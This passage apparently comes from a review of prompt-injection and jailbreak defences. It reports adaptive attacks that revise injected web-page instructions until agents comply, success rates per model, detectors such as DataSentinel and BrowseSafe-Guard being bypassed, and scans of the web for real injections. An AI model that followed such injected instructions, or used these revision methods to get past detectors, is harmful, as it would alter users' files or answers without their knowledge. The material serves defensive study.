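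An independent test by Nasr and colleagues gave much worse results. They used two of the same tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and tried to make the model perform one when its developer had asked for the other. The attack got past DataSentinel in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. DataSentinel's known weakness when both tasks are identical doesn't explain this, because these tasks are different. Both are simple classification tasks, though, so the result is weaker evidence about injections that make an agent send an email. The most likely explanation is that DataSentinel's training covers only attacks similar to those its simulated attacker finds, and that attacker could change only the joining string.

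### BrowseSafe-Adapt

BrowseSafe-Adapt tests whole agents. Chen and colleagues built it on the injected web pages in BrowseSafe++. Each case places an agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the pages, files, messages and tools that the task needs. The researchers define beforehand what counts as a successful attack, such as a particular change to a file. The software tries the original injection first. If it fails, one language model reviews what the agent did and another revises the injection, with a limit of 64 attempts in total. The user's task and the rest of the page stay the same.

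The table gives the share of 1,024 tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns split the final result by whether the attacker aimed to alter the agent's answer or change something in the sandbox.

| Agent | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Altered answer | Changed sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
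| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 looks safer than Sonnet 5 against the original injections but less safe against the revised ones. A static test can therefore mislead a buyer about which agent is safer, as well as how safe each one is.

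The researchers repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, screening every page:

| Attempts allowed | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of pages containing the original injections. After the attacker revised the injections, they got past the guard and achieved their goal on 82.8% of tasks. The guard still slowed the attacker, who reached only 70% success after 16 attempts, compared with 79% within 8 attempts against the unprotected agent.

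Users may not notice when such an attack works. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in the protected agent's sandbox, the agent also completed the user's task.

The simulated attacker had some advantages over a real one. It received an analysis of the agent's actions and a list of the goal conditions it had not yet met, and it could reset the sandbox after every failure. Real attackers could get similar feedback by rehearsing on their own copy of an agent, but not by planting a page and waiting for an agent to read it. The test also left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers included in their detection tests.

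### Time to break

A success rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows. If every system eventually fails, the rate is 100% for all of them and can't be used to tell which are harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, therefore also records how long its experts need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But for requests about biological misuse, finding one took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier.

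In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) said the time needed to jailbreak a model had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He attributed the increase to developers' targeted investment, for instance in separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, with capability explaining about 10% of the variation in resistance. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a whole model would be misleading.

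Time to break is useful because it approximates the effort an attacker needs. Seven hours of expert work would put off most casual users but not a well-funded group. However, time to break measures only the effort of finding the first jailbreak. If the finder publishes it, the next person needs a few minutes, at least until the developer responds.

The measure is also noisy. If success came at random and took 7 hours on average, about one expert in four would succeed within 2 hours. The result depends on the experts' skill and tools, and on what counts as a break. The red-teaming hours reported for Constitutional Classifiers++ are a total across many people, so they aren't comparable with AISI's 7 hours.

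### Injections found on the public web

Scans of the web give some idea of what attackers are doing outside tests. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2–3 billion web pages a month. Google first searched for common attack phrases. It then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match and assess whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

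The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away from a site. Google also found a small number that tried to steal data and some that tried to delete a user's files, but judged them unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, which makes the increase hard to interpret. If the numbers were small, such as a rise from 50 pages to 66, the increase could easily be chance.

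For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They searched for phrases because running trained detectors on that many pages would have taken too much computation. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, on 9,676 pages. Of the confirmed injections, 5,408 were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. They accepted all header matches without reviewing them individually.

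This is about one page in 124,000. If a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% screened a random sample of these pages, about one alarm in 1,550 would be real. Agents may visit quite different pages, so one in 124,000 is a rough guide to the base rate they face.

Most of the injections were also ineffective. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the injections when they received plain text, but the rate was 0.2–1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

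Across the web archive and two other sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Forcepoint, a security company, also found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But site owners copying a published example would produce the same pattern.

These scans provide little evidence about adaptive attackers, because both began with lists of known phrases. An injection reworded to avoid those phrases would not appear in the results. Common Crawl also leaves out emails, private documents and most social media, which an attacker who wants a particular company's data would have more reason to use.

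### How defenders respond

Developers can retrain a detector on new attacks, which greatly improved 0DIN's classifier. Retraining has to continue because the mix of attacks changes. In Chen and colleagues' collection, attempts to give the model a new role rose from 21% of new injections in late 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. Each retrained version needs a new threshold and fresh tests for false alarms. If developers collect training data only from alarms, the detector will keep missing the attacks it already misses.

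If a detector withholds its scores, attackers can't tell from the verdict alone whether a revision brought them closer to success. But withholding scores also prevents honest customers from setting their own thresholds, and it doesn't protect a detector that attackers can download. Nasr and colleagues found that human testers succeeded even with limited feedback, so hiding scores probably delays skilled attackers more than it stops them.

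Limits on attempts can have a larger effect. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, cutting the attacker's attempts from 64 to 8 reduced the attack success rate from 84% to 60%. But false alarms also count towards the limit. Suppose a service suspends anyone with five flagged messages in a month, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If false alarms are independent, about 5% of harmless users who send 200 messages a month would be suspended each month.

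Suspending accounts makes sense for jailbreaks, where the account belongs to the attacker, although a determined attacker can open another. In an indirect injection, the account belongs to the victim, so the AI system's operator has to act against the source, for instance by blocking the website. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the web archive. Blocking those sites would affect users little if the sites are obscure. The other injections were in content such as job advertisements and comments on sites that other people also use, so blocking a whole site would remove a lot of harmless material.

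Bounties can reveal weaknesses before someone exploits them. Google accepts reports through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, and Anthropic ran a bounty for its first classifiers. The developer has to pay for the rewards and for staff to check the reports. A bounty also can't guarantee that someone who finds an attack will report it if a criminal would pay more for it.

### Raising costs or limiting powers

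Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless for security, because attackers look for the 1% that work and need only one success to steal private data. On this view, assurance has to come from limiting what an agent can do. CaMeL and FIDES apply such limits, but they make the agent somewhat less useful.

Nasr and colleagues are more favourable to detectors, calling them "useful—but limited" because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. The web scans support this view, since most of the injections they found were crude. AISI's figures also suggest that safeguards can make even experts work much longer to get past them.

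How much that extra work matters depends on what an attacker can gain. If finding a wording that passes the detector costs £500, an attacker who expects £50 from a single mailbox will give up. But if the same wording works on 10,000 mailboxes, it costs 5p per mailbox, and the detector's value then depends on how quickly the operator notices the first few thefts and blocks the wording. Willison's argument is much stronger for an agent that can empty a company's bank account, because one success may be enough.

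Limits on an agent's tools also don't stop jailbreaks whose harm is in the text of the reply, or injections that only change an answer. These injections succeeded on 91% of the relevant tasks even with BrowseSafe-Guard in place.
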